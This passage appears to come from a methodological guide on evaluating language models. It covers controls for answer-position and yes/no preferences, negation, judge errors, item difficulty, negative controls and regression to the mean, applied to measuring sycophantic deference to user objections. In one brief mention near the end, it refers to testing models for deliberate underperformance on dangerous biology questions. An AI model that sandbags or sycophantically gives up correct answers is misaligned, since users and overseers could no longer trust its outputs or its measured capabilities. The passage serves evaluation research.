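Strictly negating a question keeps the tested fact the same but can make the question harder. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open models often answer questions with negation wrongly even though parts of the network process the negation correctly. Attention in the later layers promotes simple shortcuts, and switching off the parts responsible greatly improved accuracy. A model can therefore fail a negated Sharks question even if it has processed the passage correctly.

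The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models often scored more than 50% worse when a prompt was negated, for example by asking for an incorrect answer. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of the time were even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Neither result shows how current commercial models behave, and Zhou and colleagues' detailed analysis covers only two small models, so researchers have to measure the added difficulty for the model they are testing.

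In the log-odds notation used earlier, with β for the preference for "yes", let δ be the difficulty that the reversal adds. For an item whose original answer is "yes", the log-odds of a right answer are

original: θ − bᵢ + β

reversed: θ − bᵢ − δ − β,

where θ is again the model's ability and bᵢ the item's difficulty. The "yes" version beats the "no" version by 2β + δ. For an item whose original answer is "no", the reversed question is the "yes" version, and the difference is 2β − δ. The table uses invented values, with θ − bᵢ = 2, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.8.

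| Original answer | Accuracy on original | Accuracy on reversed | "Yes" version minus "no" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90.9% | 71.1% | +19.8 points |
| No | 84.6% | 81.8% | −2.8 points |

A researcher who reversed only items with the answer "yes" would find a large preference for "yes" (a log-odds difference of 1.4), while reversing only "no" items would show a slight preference for "no" (−0.2). The average of the two differences is 0.6, which is 2β, and half the gap between them is 0.8, which is δ. Using equal numbers of both kinds of item therefore separates the word preference from the difficulty of negation. In BoolQ's natural mix, with 62% "yes" items, the average would be about 0.79, which overstates the preference by a third.

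The calculation also removes the item's own difficulty, bᵢ, because both versions share it. This solves the problem with the classroom polls, where harder "False" items and a preference for "True" looked the same. However, it assumes that reversal adds the same difficulty to both kinds of item, which may be wrong. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (2024) reports that models tend to deny true statements. They also did so on BoolQ's 3,270 validation items, but less strongly than on a harder dataset. A speculative explanation in the paper is that models judge the same content by different criteria depending on whether a statement affirms or negates it. If so, part of the gap would come from those criteria rather than from the answer word or the difficulty of parsing a negation.

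Another approach keeps the question the same but changes the answer options. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) had the model answer "yes" or "no" in one format and choose between two content answers in the other. For yes/no datasets such as BoolQ, the content answers were a statement and its negation, such as "The Sharks have won a Stanley Cup" and "The Sharks have not won a Stanley Cup". In each format, they subtracted accuracy on "yes" items from accuracy on "no" items. They measured the preference for the word "no" as half the difference between the two results.

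Suppose accuracy is 86% on "no" items and 74% on "yes" items when the options are the words "yes" and "no", but 82% and 80% when the options are statements. The gaps are 12 and 2 points, so the measure, which is half the difference between them, is 5 points. If one kind of item is harder, the effect cancels as long as it is equally large in both formats. However, the negation remains, because one of the statements now contains it.

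Song, Yu and Yoon tested four models from 2024 and found the strongest preference for "no" on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Giving the model a passage or an "I don't know" option generally weakened the preference, while telling it to reason step by step tended to strengthen it. Huang, however, found that reasoning greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's contrast, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model and task. For BoolQ, these results suggest that a word preference will be weakest on items the passage plainly settles. A researcher who measures it only on easy items may underestimate its effect on hard ones.

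## Correcting for answer preferences, or dropping fixed options

Swapping the options doubles the number of calls for a BoolQ item, and reversing the question also requires someone to rewrite it. A researcher can avoid most of this work by measuring the model's answer preference once and correcting every answer for it. A more drastic alternative is to omit the options and grade what the model writes.

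### Dividing out a letter preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of a letter as the product of two terms:

P(letter i | question, order) ∝ prior(i) × content(option printed at i).

The prior is the model's bias towards a letter, whichever option it labels, and the content term is the probability the model assigns to an option based on its content. In an ordinary prompt, each letter always appears in the same position, so the prior includes both letter bias and position bias.

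To estimate the prior, the evaluator asks an item in every rotation and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Every option appears once at every letter, so the content terms add the same amount to each letter's average. Any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior. In practice, this means taking the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities and rescaling the means to add up to 1, as in this invented example:

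| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A. Yes / B. No | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A. No / B. Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Prior | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The evaluator does this for about 5% of the items, averages their priors, and asks the remaining items only once. Suppose the model gives "A. Yes" a probability of 0.65 on a new item. Dividing 0.65 by 0.71 and 0.35 by 0.29, then rescaling, gives "yes" a probability of 0.43, so the corrected answer is "no". On BoolQ's validation items, this method takes about 3,430 calls per condition, compared with 6,540 for a full swap, and doesn't require the answer key.

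Zheng and colleagues found that the estimate hardly changed whether they used 2% or 20% of the items. The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and it turned more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. It takes more computation without access to probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they had to approximate the probabilities by sampling 100 answers.

PriDe has two limits for measuring behaviour. Ok and colleagues found that dividing out a prior leaves the flip rate unchanged. PriDe also can't remove a preference for the word "yes", because that word is part of the option's content and moves with it when the options are reordered.

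### Measuring the preference with empty prompts

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measure the preference without any real questions. They send the model 1,000 prompts that ask it to choose one of several meaningless options, and record how often it picks each place. If it picks place i with probability pᵢ, they put the right answer there with probability qᵢ proportional to 1/pᵢ, so that it lands most often where the model least likes to guess. A model that guesses by place alone is then right with probability

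ℓ = p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ),

which is at most 1/n. They also move the wrong option most similar to the right one away from it, and remove the labels or make them identical.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four-option questions, ℓ was 0.004. Jeong and colleagues regard this low value as a strength, but a random key gives an ℓ of exactly 1/n for every model, as shown earlier. Pushing ℓ below that penalises models for having a preference. Suppose two models each know 80% of the answers and guess the rest, one evenly and the other with Sonnet's preference. Both would score 85% with a random key. Under SCOPE, the first would still score 85%, but the second would score 80.1%.

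The penalty also affects comparisons between conditions. If a model picks the first of two places 80% of the time when guessing, ℓ is 0.32. An objection that makes it guess on 10% of the items it used to get right would lower its score by 5 points with a random key but by 6.8 points under SCOPE, so the model would seem to give in more under SCOPE.

The evidence that SCOPE improves measurement is weak. On 500 commonsense questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 419 correctly in at least three of five repetitions without SCOPE and 417 with it. The number of questions to which it gave the same wrong answer every time rose from 34 to 59. The number it got right every time rose from 96 to 104 according to the paper's text, but from 337 to 398 according to its table.

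In a preliminary experiment, Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and shuffled the options, and Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.6% to 23.8%. They interpret the lower score as its true skill. Either change alone lowered its accuracy by at most 3 points. Three other models also fell to roughly the level of guessing, so an error in matching the answers to the shuffled options seems a more likely explanation.

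### Uniform labels and nonsense questions

Evaluators can also remove the letters so the model has no letter to prefer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put a dash in front of every option and tell the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small text-similarity model then finds the option closest to the reply. This adds about 3% to the computing time.

To test the method, they built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions with four options each, all made of random words. One option, chosen at random, counts as right, so the expected score is 25%. They gave thirteen open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters five worked examples before each question, and moved the right answer to each position in turn in both the examples and the question. With ordinary letters, average scores ranged from 40.3% for Ministral 3 8B to 95.4% for GPT-OSS-20B.

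These scores reflect more than a fixed preference for a letter. When the answer to every example is C and the right answer is also C, a model can score 100% by copying that letter. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning even included references to the examples' answers.

When dashes replaced the option letters and models had to write out their answers, eight of the models averaged between 27% and 33%. According to the conference summary of *ABCD*, most models that had scored 95% fell back to about 25%, but the two with averages above 95% still scored 49% and 54%. Having models write out the answer lowered scores more than replacing the letters did.

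On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between placements fell by about two-thirds. Part of that drop occurred because copying the examples no longer raised models' scores. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, is the fairest test of a fixed preference because Nowak and colleagues left its examples unchanged. The variance there fell by about half. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the variance hardly changed, and average accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

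Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the dashes do not remove any preference for a particular position. The dashes would also help little with BoolQ, where writing out the option means writing "yes" or "no".

### Does the preference carry over?

These methods all assume that a preference measured on some prompts holds on others. PriDe applies an estimate from a few items to the rest, and SCOPE applies one from empty prompts to real questions. Nowak and colleagues' method needs no estimate, but justifying it with nonsense questions assumes that a preference that weakens on nonsense will also weaken on real questions. The MMLU-Pro result gives reason to doubt that assumption.

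For PriDe, the assumption holds reasonably well between subjects. Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior on one group of subjects and applied it to another. This still reduced the preference but sometimes lowered accuracy slightly when the subjects were very different, so they recommend estimating the prior again in such cases. Changing the prompt is riskier. For example, LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely when the prompt had no worked examples, but too often when it had five.

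A study of deference deliberately changes the prompt between conditions, which can also change the model's answer preference from β₀ in the neutral condition to β₁ in the tested condition. If the researcher estimates only β₀ and subtracts it in both conditions, the difference β₁ − β₀ remains in the tested condition and can imitate a target effect. The researcher therefore needs a separate estimate for each condition. For BoolQ, this takes about 160 extra calls per condition, so there is little reason to skip it.

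### Signal detection for yes/no items

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to handle a preference for the word "yes". It assumes that the model answers "yes" when its evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A hit is a "yes" to an item whose right answer is "yes", and a false alarm is a "yes" to an item whose right answer is "no". With H and F for the rates of hits and false alarms, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

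d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of item. The criterion, c, is positive if the model is biased toward answering "no" and negative if it is biased toward answering "yes".

The table shows a hypothetical model's answers in a neutral condition and two ways an objection might change them. Accuracy is for a set in which "yes" is the right answer to 62% of the questions.

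| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 82.4% |
| Says "no" more often | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | +0.38 | 77.6% |
| Gives up right answers of both kinds | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.42 | −0.33 | 77.4% |

Accuracy falls by about 5 points in both cases. In the second row, the whole fall comes from a shift in the criterion, and the model distinguishes the items as well as before. In the third row, d′ falls, as one would expect if the model gave in to the user regardless of its first answer. Researchers can calculate d′ and the criterion from ordinary answers, without swapping options or accessing probabilities.

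The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for each of the two kinds of item is normally distributed, with equal variance. The model in the earlier example, which knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, doesn't fit this assumption. If 90% of its guesses are "yes", H is 0.96, F is 0.36 and d′ is 2.11. If half of them are "yes", H is 0.80, F is 0.20 and d′ is 1.68. So d′ changes even though the model's knowledge hasn't. Accuracy on a balanced key, a simpler measure, would be 80% in both cases.

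Unequal variances cause a similar error. As the criterion moves, z(H) plotted against z(F) forms a line whose slope is 1 if the variances are equal. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a slope of 0.7, moving the criterion to lower F from 0.30 to 0.10 would lower H only to 0.77, and d′ would rise from 1.81 to 2.03 with no change in ability. But Cacioli measured how well a model's confidence separated its own right and wrong answers, so the slopes for yes/no questions may differ.

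*Represented but misread* (2026) supports the method more directly. It reports that attempts to shift the response bias of several open models mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. It also describes the criterion as a property of the model and prompt together, so a criterion measured under one prompt is a poor guide to the criterion under another. For example, telling a post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B how common each answer was shifted its log-odds by 10.65 with one wording and 5.61 with another.

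In a single condition, c also can't distinguish a preference for "yes" from harder "no" items, the same problem as in the classroom polls. The change in c between two conditions is more informative, because both use the same items. For models that make almost no errors, both measures become unstable, since z goes to negative infinity as a rate approaches 0 and to positive infinity as it approaches 1.

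### Grading free answers

Removing the answer options prevents a model from favoring one because of its letter or position. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The model writes an answer after seeing only the question, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to know how to solve the problem.

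They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, for which a program can reliably check free answers. The table shows how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, judge with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
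| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

On two other benchmarks, people graded the answers, and recent models judging whether replies matched the reference answers agreed with them about as consistently as two people agreed with each other. Testing this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options.

In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself, so the low figure for multiple choice doesn't measure position preference. Options can reveal a lot about the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on MMLU-Pro's options without the questions, it chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Dropping the options removes the position preference, but it also changes the task from choosing an answer to producing one.

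### How much the format changes the result

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of 11 models on the same GPQA questions fell from 66% to 51% without the answer options. Much of this drop could be the loss of lucky guesses. A model that knew 55% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score 66%.

Listing options can also lead models to wrong answers. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares results with and without options on questions about long recordings. Leaving aside partly correct replies, 19% of all model–question pairs were right only with options and 6% only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when it was listed.

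For measures of behaviour, the change can go either way. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 items in both formats. Without options, average scores fell by 9.2 points on MMLU but rose by 4.8 on a test of social bias and by 19.6 on a test of sycophancy, where a higher score means less siding with the user. Two models show what this can do to a comparison:

| Answers that didn't side with the user | With options | Free answers |
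|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 looks less sycophantic than Opus in one format and more sycophantic in the other. The figures don't show which format is right. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the free ones, so the difference between the formats' results combines the effects of format and grader, as Gringras points out. The test also had only 70 sycophancy items. Still, a researcher who wants to rank models by sycophancy should test them in both formats.

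Some results do hold when the answer format changes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two small models' answers to opinion questions were about as far from people's answers with fixed options as without them, despite large order effects with fixed options.

### The judge's own errors

Free answers replace the model's preferences with the errors of a judge. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of wrong replies and rejects a share b of right ones. If the model is right with probability p, its measured accuracy is

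p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If a and b are the same in both conditions, a real change in p is multiplied by 1 − a − b when measured. With both error rates at 5%, a 10-point effect would look like 9 points, which is tolerable. But an objection may make replies longer or more hedged, and so harder to grade. If b rises from 5% to 10% while the model is still right 80% of the time, measured accuracy falls by 4 points and the model appears to have given in. Because a change in the judge's error rates can look like a target effect, just as a change in preference can, the researcher should have people check a sample of replies from each condition.

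The size of the errors depends on the task. Huang's two judges agreed on 99.3% of replies, but they only had to identify which of two courses of action a model had chosen. Grading is harder when many wordings could be right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the share of GPQA questions that every model failed was 24.1% if all five judges had to accept an answer and 3.8% if only one had to. Simple text matching can be worse. A check found that Cacioli's program had rejected 30.1% of right answers, mostly because its lists of accepted answers were incomplete or the replies were wordy.

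Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge, for example by giving several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-answer scores, so that readers can question the result if a model does well only with the judge.

### Questions that need their options

Some questions make little sense without their options, and others have several good answers unless the options rule some out. When Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, they lost more than half of their items, and those that remained came disproportionately from science and mathematics. Filtering in this way changes the mix of subjects and probably the difficulty of the questions. If a study compares two groups of items, the filter may remove more from one group than the other and create the kind of false difference described earlier.

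BoolQ largely avoids this problem because its questions make sense without a list of options. A researcher can give the model the passage, ask whether the Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, and let it reply in its own words. A free reply also allows more than two outcomes. After an objection, a model that defers may write that the Sharks have won, while one that has only become less certain may write that it isn't sure.

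The question still proposes an answer, so a model that tends to affirm or reject proposals can also do so in a full sentence. Asking "How many Stanley Cups have the San Jose Sharks won?" would avoid this. But someone has to write such a question for every item, and the new version may be easier or harder than the original.

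## Matched and stable controls for question difficulty

After a researcher balances the printed order, answer words and answer key of a BoolQ test, the test will still mix items that the model almost always gets right with items it often gets wrong. Difficulty needs separate controls because researchers can't rotate an item's difficulty for a given model the way they can rotate its options.

Asking the same items in both conditions removes the main effect of difficulty, but two groups of items can still give different results because one contains more hard items. To control for this, some researchers compare items that are equally hard for the model, or measure how many answers would have changed without the tested feature.

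### Matching items

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model gives in to objections more readily when the passage only implies the answer, as in the Sharks item, than when the passage states it. In BoolQ, items with implied answers are probably harder and more often have the key "no", so a raw comparison would not separate the effect of implied answers from the effects of difficulty and the key.

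To control for difficulty, the researcher pairs each item that needs an inference with one whose passage states the answer directly. If the model gets the Sharks item right in 17 of 20 neutral attempts, a good partner would be another sports item with a passage of similar length, the correct answer "no" and 16 to 18 right answers out of 20. Matching on neutral accuracy gives both items about the same room for accuracy to rise or fall. Matching on the correct answer keeps a shift toward the word "no" from affecting the two groups differently.

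Questions also need to be matched by topic, because difficulty doesn't account for all the differences between subjects. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models with counterarguments and reports that how often they changed their answers varied strongly by subject. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared models within the Llama and Qwen families and found that Llama 3.1 declined in physics and improved in law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse.

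Researchers can match items closely when they can read the model's probabilities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) formed 315 pairs of statements about the locations of cities for Llama 3.2 3B. On average, the statements in a pair differed by only 0.004 in the probability that the model believed them, but by 0.235 in a separate score for how stable the belief was, so comparing them could show what stability adds to probability.

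Matching discards items that have no partner of similar difficulty. If most inference items are hard and most others are easy, the result will apply only to the few items in the difficulty range that both groups share.

### Difficulty for other models

Twenty neutral attempts per item take many calls. A method that needs fewer calls sorts items into bands, or strata, by how often other models get them right, and compares groups within each band.

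Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, used this method to test how models respond to claims about what a source had answered. They put 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu) to four models under 11 prompts, for 220,000 answers in total. For each question, seven of the prompts attributed the same wrong option to a source, for example "A subject expert chose option X." The main measure is how often a model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly under the neutral prompt.

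| Model | "A subject expert chose…" | "Most people who saw this question chose…" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| All four | 41.1% | 12.5% |

Difficulty can't explain the gap between the two columns, because both cues came with the same items and pointed to the same wrong options. The gap isn't necessarily a fault in the models either, since an expert's opinion is usually better evidence than a majority's. When the prompt gave the source's accuracy, Gemma followed the source on 1.3% of items at a stated accuracy of 20% and on 58.6% at 90%. GPT-5.4 followed it at nearly the same rate in both cases, 7.4% and 9.6%.

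To group items by difficulty, Ravikiran and Vohra scored each item by the share of the other three models that got it right. Leaving out the tested model matters because its neutral answer already determines whether the item counts. The table pools results across the models and four of the cues.

| Items | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (all three other models right) | 6.6% | 16.1% |
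| Hard (none of the three right) | 27.8% | 44.8% |

Models followed wrong cues far more often on hard items in both languages. The gap between the languages was 9.5 points on easy items, 9.6 on medium ones and 17.1 on hard ones, so giving both languages the same mix of difficulty levels would still leave a gap of at least 9.5 points. This doesn't establish an effect of language, because the two languages have different questions and three models can sort items by difficulty only very coarsely. Ravikiran and Vohra make no causal claim about language.

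The hard stratum contains items that one model got right once when three others failed, and many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that would have changed anyway. The audit included a prompt with a harmless extra sentence, but it doesn't report how often that sentence moved a model to the same wrong option. Small rates, such as the 1.3% of items on which Claude followed another AI assistant, therefore have no baseline.

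### An intercept for each item

A regression can absorb difficulty without measuring it. Let the log-odds of a right answer to item i be

αᵢ + τc,

where c is 0 in the neutral condition and 1 in the tested one. The intercept αᵢ takes in everything about the item that stays constant, including its difficulty, topic, length and key.

With one answer per condition, an item that the model gets right twice or wrong twice carries no information about τ. The estimate depends only on the items that changed:

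τ = ln(items gained / items lost).

In the earlier example where accuracy fell from 880 to 760 out of 1,000, suppose the model lost 150 right answers and gained 30. Then τ is ln(30/150) = −1.61. Calculating the change from the two averages gives only ln(760/240) − ln(880/120) = −0.84. Both figures are correct. The first is the effect on a single item, and the second is the effect on the whole set, which is smaller because accuracy on very easy and very hard items barely changes.

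Fitting this model by ordinary logistic regression, with a separate variable for each item and only two answers per item, doubles the estimate of τ to −3.22. Conditional logistic regression, which uses only how the right answers are divided between the conditions, avoids this error.

To compare two groups of items, the researcher adds a term γcg, where g is 1 for items in the tested group. The coefficient γ measures how much more the condition affects that group, but only if the condition's effect in log-odds doesn't depend on difficulty. If uncertain items move more even on this scale, γ will be non-zero just because one group has more of them. Matching is therefore still necessary in a model with item intercepts.

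### How often answers change anyway

In a neutral re-ask, the researcher puts the same item to the model again without the tested feature. This step is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that compare other models' replies and found that, at this setting, identical prompts still produced different verdicts 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

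Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, give a formula for subtracting such changes. They tested whether giving a question-answering system a sevenfold larger collection of web pages to search changed its answers to 400 questions. They collected two answers to each question with each collection. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, which leaves an excess of 10.25 percentage points. Accuracy changed by only 1.5 points.

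For a yes/no item, the formula has a simple form. Let the model be right with probability p₀ in the neutral condition and p₁ in the tested one. Independent answers from the two conditions differ with probability p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀). Subtracting the average disagreement within the conditions leaves

(p₀ − p₁)².

A complete reversal therefore counts as 100 points, but a fall from 90% to 80% counts as only 1. This makes the measure good at finding a few items whose answers change completely. In Ning and Li's data, 40 questions had the same answer twice with the small collection and a different answer twice with the large one, and these 40 supplied 10.00 of the 10.25 points. The measure is poor at detecting an objection that makes many answers slightly less reliable. Subtracting only the neutral disagreement is more sensitive to such small changes. In the example of a fall from 90% to 80%,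 answers differ between conditions 26% of the time and between neutral attempts 18% of the time, a difference of 8 points.

When a user objects to an answer the model has already given, the baseline has to come from asking the question again with that answer still in the conversation. Huang and Zhang inserted answers that the models gave in only a minority of their own attempts. The models then returned to their usual answer only 53% as often as in fresh attempts. When the conversation also contained a written rationale for the minority answer, the figure fell to about 40%. Estimating the baseline from fresh conversations would therefore lead a researcher to subtract too much.

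### Irrelevant text as a negative control

A neutral re-ask omits both the objection and the extra message that contains it. To measure the effect of an extra message by itself, the researcher can add one unrelated to the answer.

Epidemiologists would call this a negative control. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a valid negative control must not cause the outcome under study and must be subject to the same biases as the exposure it stands in for. If the control still appears to have an effect, something other than the exposure is producing it. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that political scientists and economists use a closely related check called a placebo test.

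Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the effect of irrelevant text. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question and collected 20 answers with this text and 20 without it. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with the last two columns corrected for noise.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring its direction | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
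|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy mostly stayed about the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's limits, warns that a control can show almost no effect because opposing biases cancel. In addition to accuracy, a researcher should therefore check how many answers the irrelevant text changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

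The noise correction is necessary because an absolute change can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive average. Zhang and colleagues drew two artificial groups from the neutral answers, calculated the same measure for them, and subtracted the result.

They also found that the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions were uncorrelated between models, so another model's results are of little use for predicting which items the irrelevant text will disturb. A model's own uncertainty is a better guide to the size of the change, though not to its direction. The rank correlation between uncertainty and size of change was 0.66 in one raw estimate that used the same answers to calculate both, but it fell to 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues used separate answers for each. The association persisted in log-odds, so uncertain questions seem to be more sensitive, beyond the fact that their probabilities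 have more room to change. Item intercepts can't remove this dependence of sensitivity on uncertainty.

The irrelevant text should resemble the objection. Ten thousand made-up tokens are a poor control for one short sentence, although Zhang and colleagues found some instability with as few as ten tokens. In the SycEval audit, Gupta and colleagues used a sentence as long as the instruction they were testing.

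"Are you sure?" is also a poor negative control, because it expresses doubt, which gives the model a reason to change its answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares contentless pushback to a stated wrong opinion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the contentless pushback changed 38.6% of answers and the opinion changed 32.8%. Subtracting the first rate from the second would suggest that this model doesn't defer at all. Gemma 2 9B changed only 0.8% of its answers after contentless pushback.

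A single irrelevant sentence may be unusually harmless or disruptive. Bots and colleagues describe a method that uses many negative controls to estimate how large false effects typically are; its first two applications used 37 and 67 controls. A researcher could likewise try several dozen irrelevant sentences and check whether the objection's effect falls outside the range of their effects.

### Stable items as controls

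Another kind of control uses different items instead of a different prompt. A stable control (not a standard term) is an item that the model answers the same way in repeated neutral attempts, which the researcher then runs under the tested condition. If the new prompt breaks the answer parser or makes the model ignore the passage, the researcher can see the problem in the stable items, because their answers hardly ever change otherwise.

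A stable item is not a negative control in the epidemiologists' sense. Such a control must be unaffected by the influence being tested, but as exposed to ordinary disturbances as the items it is compared with. A model may defer even on questions it is sure about. On the moral questions that Huang and Zhang used, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed Claude Sonnet 5's answers by 17.5 points even where all 21 of its neutral answers had agreed. Ordinary disturbances also tend to affect stable items less than uncertain ones.

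Agreement between a few answers is also weak evidence of stability. If k neutral answers are all the same, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the probability of a different answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This limit is 63% after three answers, 26% after ten and 13% after 21. Lowering it to 5% requires 59 identical answers.

The main danger is in comparing stable items with changeable ones. Items that a model answers the same way every time are usually easy, so such a comparison brings back the difference in difficulty that the control was supposed to remove. Suppose an objection raises the flip rate from 12% to 30% on the tested items and from 2% to 5% on the stable controls:

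| | Tested items | Stable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, neutral re-ask | 12% | 2% |
| Flips after the objection | 30% | 5% |
| Increase in points | 18 | 3 |
| Ratio of the rates | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The objection's effect was 15 percentage points larger on the tested items. With 1,000 independent answers in each cell, that difference is more than seven standard errors. As ratios of rates, the effects are identical, and the odds ratios differ slightly, by about 0.7 standard errors. The same data can therefore support a strong claim or none, depending on the scale.

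Log-odds are a reasonable default because the equation used here for preferences and difficulty is additive on that scale. But a model may not follow the equation, and Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that uncertain items really are more sensitive. It is safer to match the controls on neutral flip rate, so that the choice of scale matters less. If the controls also had a neutral flip rate of 12%, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise it to about 26%, and the comparison with 30% would be similar on any scale.

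The researcher therefore has to match the two groups on neutral accuracy and stability. In the earlier test for deliberate underperformance, this means comparing stable items from ordinary biology with stable items from dangerous biology. Uncertain items from both subjects can form a second comparison.

### Regression to the mean

Choosing items by the model's own answers creates another false effect. A test of whether an objection makes the model give up right answers usually starts with the items it got right. Some of those answers were lucky, so the model will sometimes get those items wrong when asked again, even without an objection.

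Suppose that a model has a 95% chance of a right answer on half of the items and a 60% chance on the other half. Of all items, it gets 77.5% right on the first attempt. Hard items make up 0.30/0.775 = 38.7% of these, so the share of wrong answers on a neutral re-ask is

0.613 × 5% + 0.387 × 40% = 18.5%.

| Right answers required | Items kept | Hard items among them | Wrong on the next neutral attempt |
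|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| 3 out of 3 | 53.7% | 20.1% | 12.0% |
| 10 out of 10 | 30.2% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

If screening requires only one right answer, an objection that had no effect would still seem to overturn almost one right answer in five. Requiring three right answers lowers this to 12%, and requiring ten still leaves the 5% error rate of the easy items. Stricter screening also discards most of the hard items, so the study measures deference only where the model is most certain.

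The effect cancels out over the full set of items. When re-asked 1,000 items, the model misses about 144 that it first got right and correctly answers about 144 that it first got wrong. *Beyond the Mean* reports this pattern in real data, with accuracy mostly falling on items where it was initially high and mostly rising on items where it was initially low.

Psychologists have made the same mistake with people. In *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, Yu and Chen (2015) had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces twice, half an hour apart. Between the two ratings, the students believed that a group's average rating was on the screen but invisible to them. A computer had set these averages above or below each student's first rating. The usual analysis showed a highly significant tendency to conform to these averages, even though nobody had seen them.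 This happened because extreme first ratings had moved back toward the middle. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with matched first ratings or included the first rating in a regression.

Adjusting for the first answer doesn't work the same way for yes/no items. If the researcher keeps only items with right first answers, every item has the same first answer and there is nothing to adjust for. The researcher needs either repeated neutral answers or a control condition with the same selected items. For clinical trials, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends similar measures, including repeated measurements before treatment and crossover designs, in which each patient receives both treatment and control. A crossover trial needs a pause long enough for the first treatment to wear off, while with a language model, starting a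 new conversation is usually enough.

Matching two groups on a single right answer doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose we have the same two kinds of item, but 20% of the ordinary biology questions and 60% of the dangerous ones are hard. Among the questions the model got right once, it would get 9.8% of the ordinary ones and 22.0% of the dangerous ones wrong on a neutral re-ask. The groups would be matched at 100% accuracy, but their error rates on the re-ask would still differ by 12 points without any treatment.

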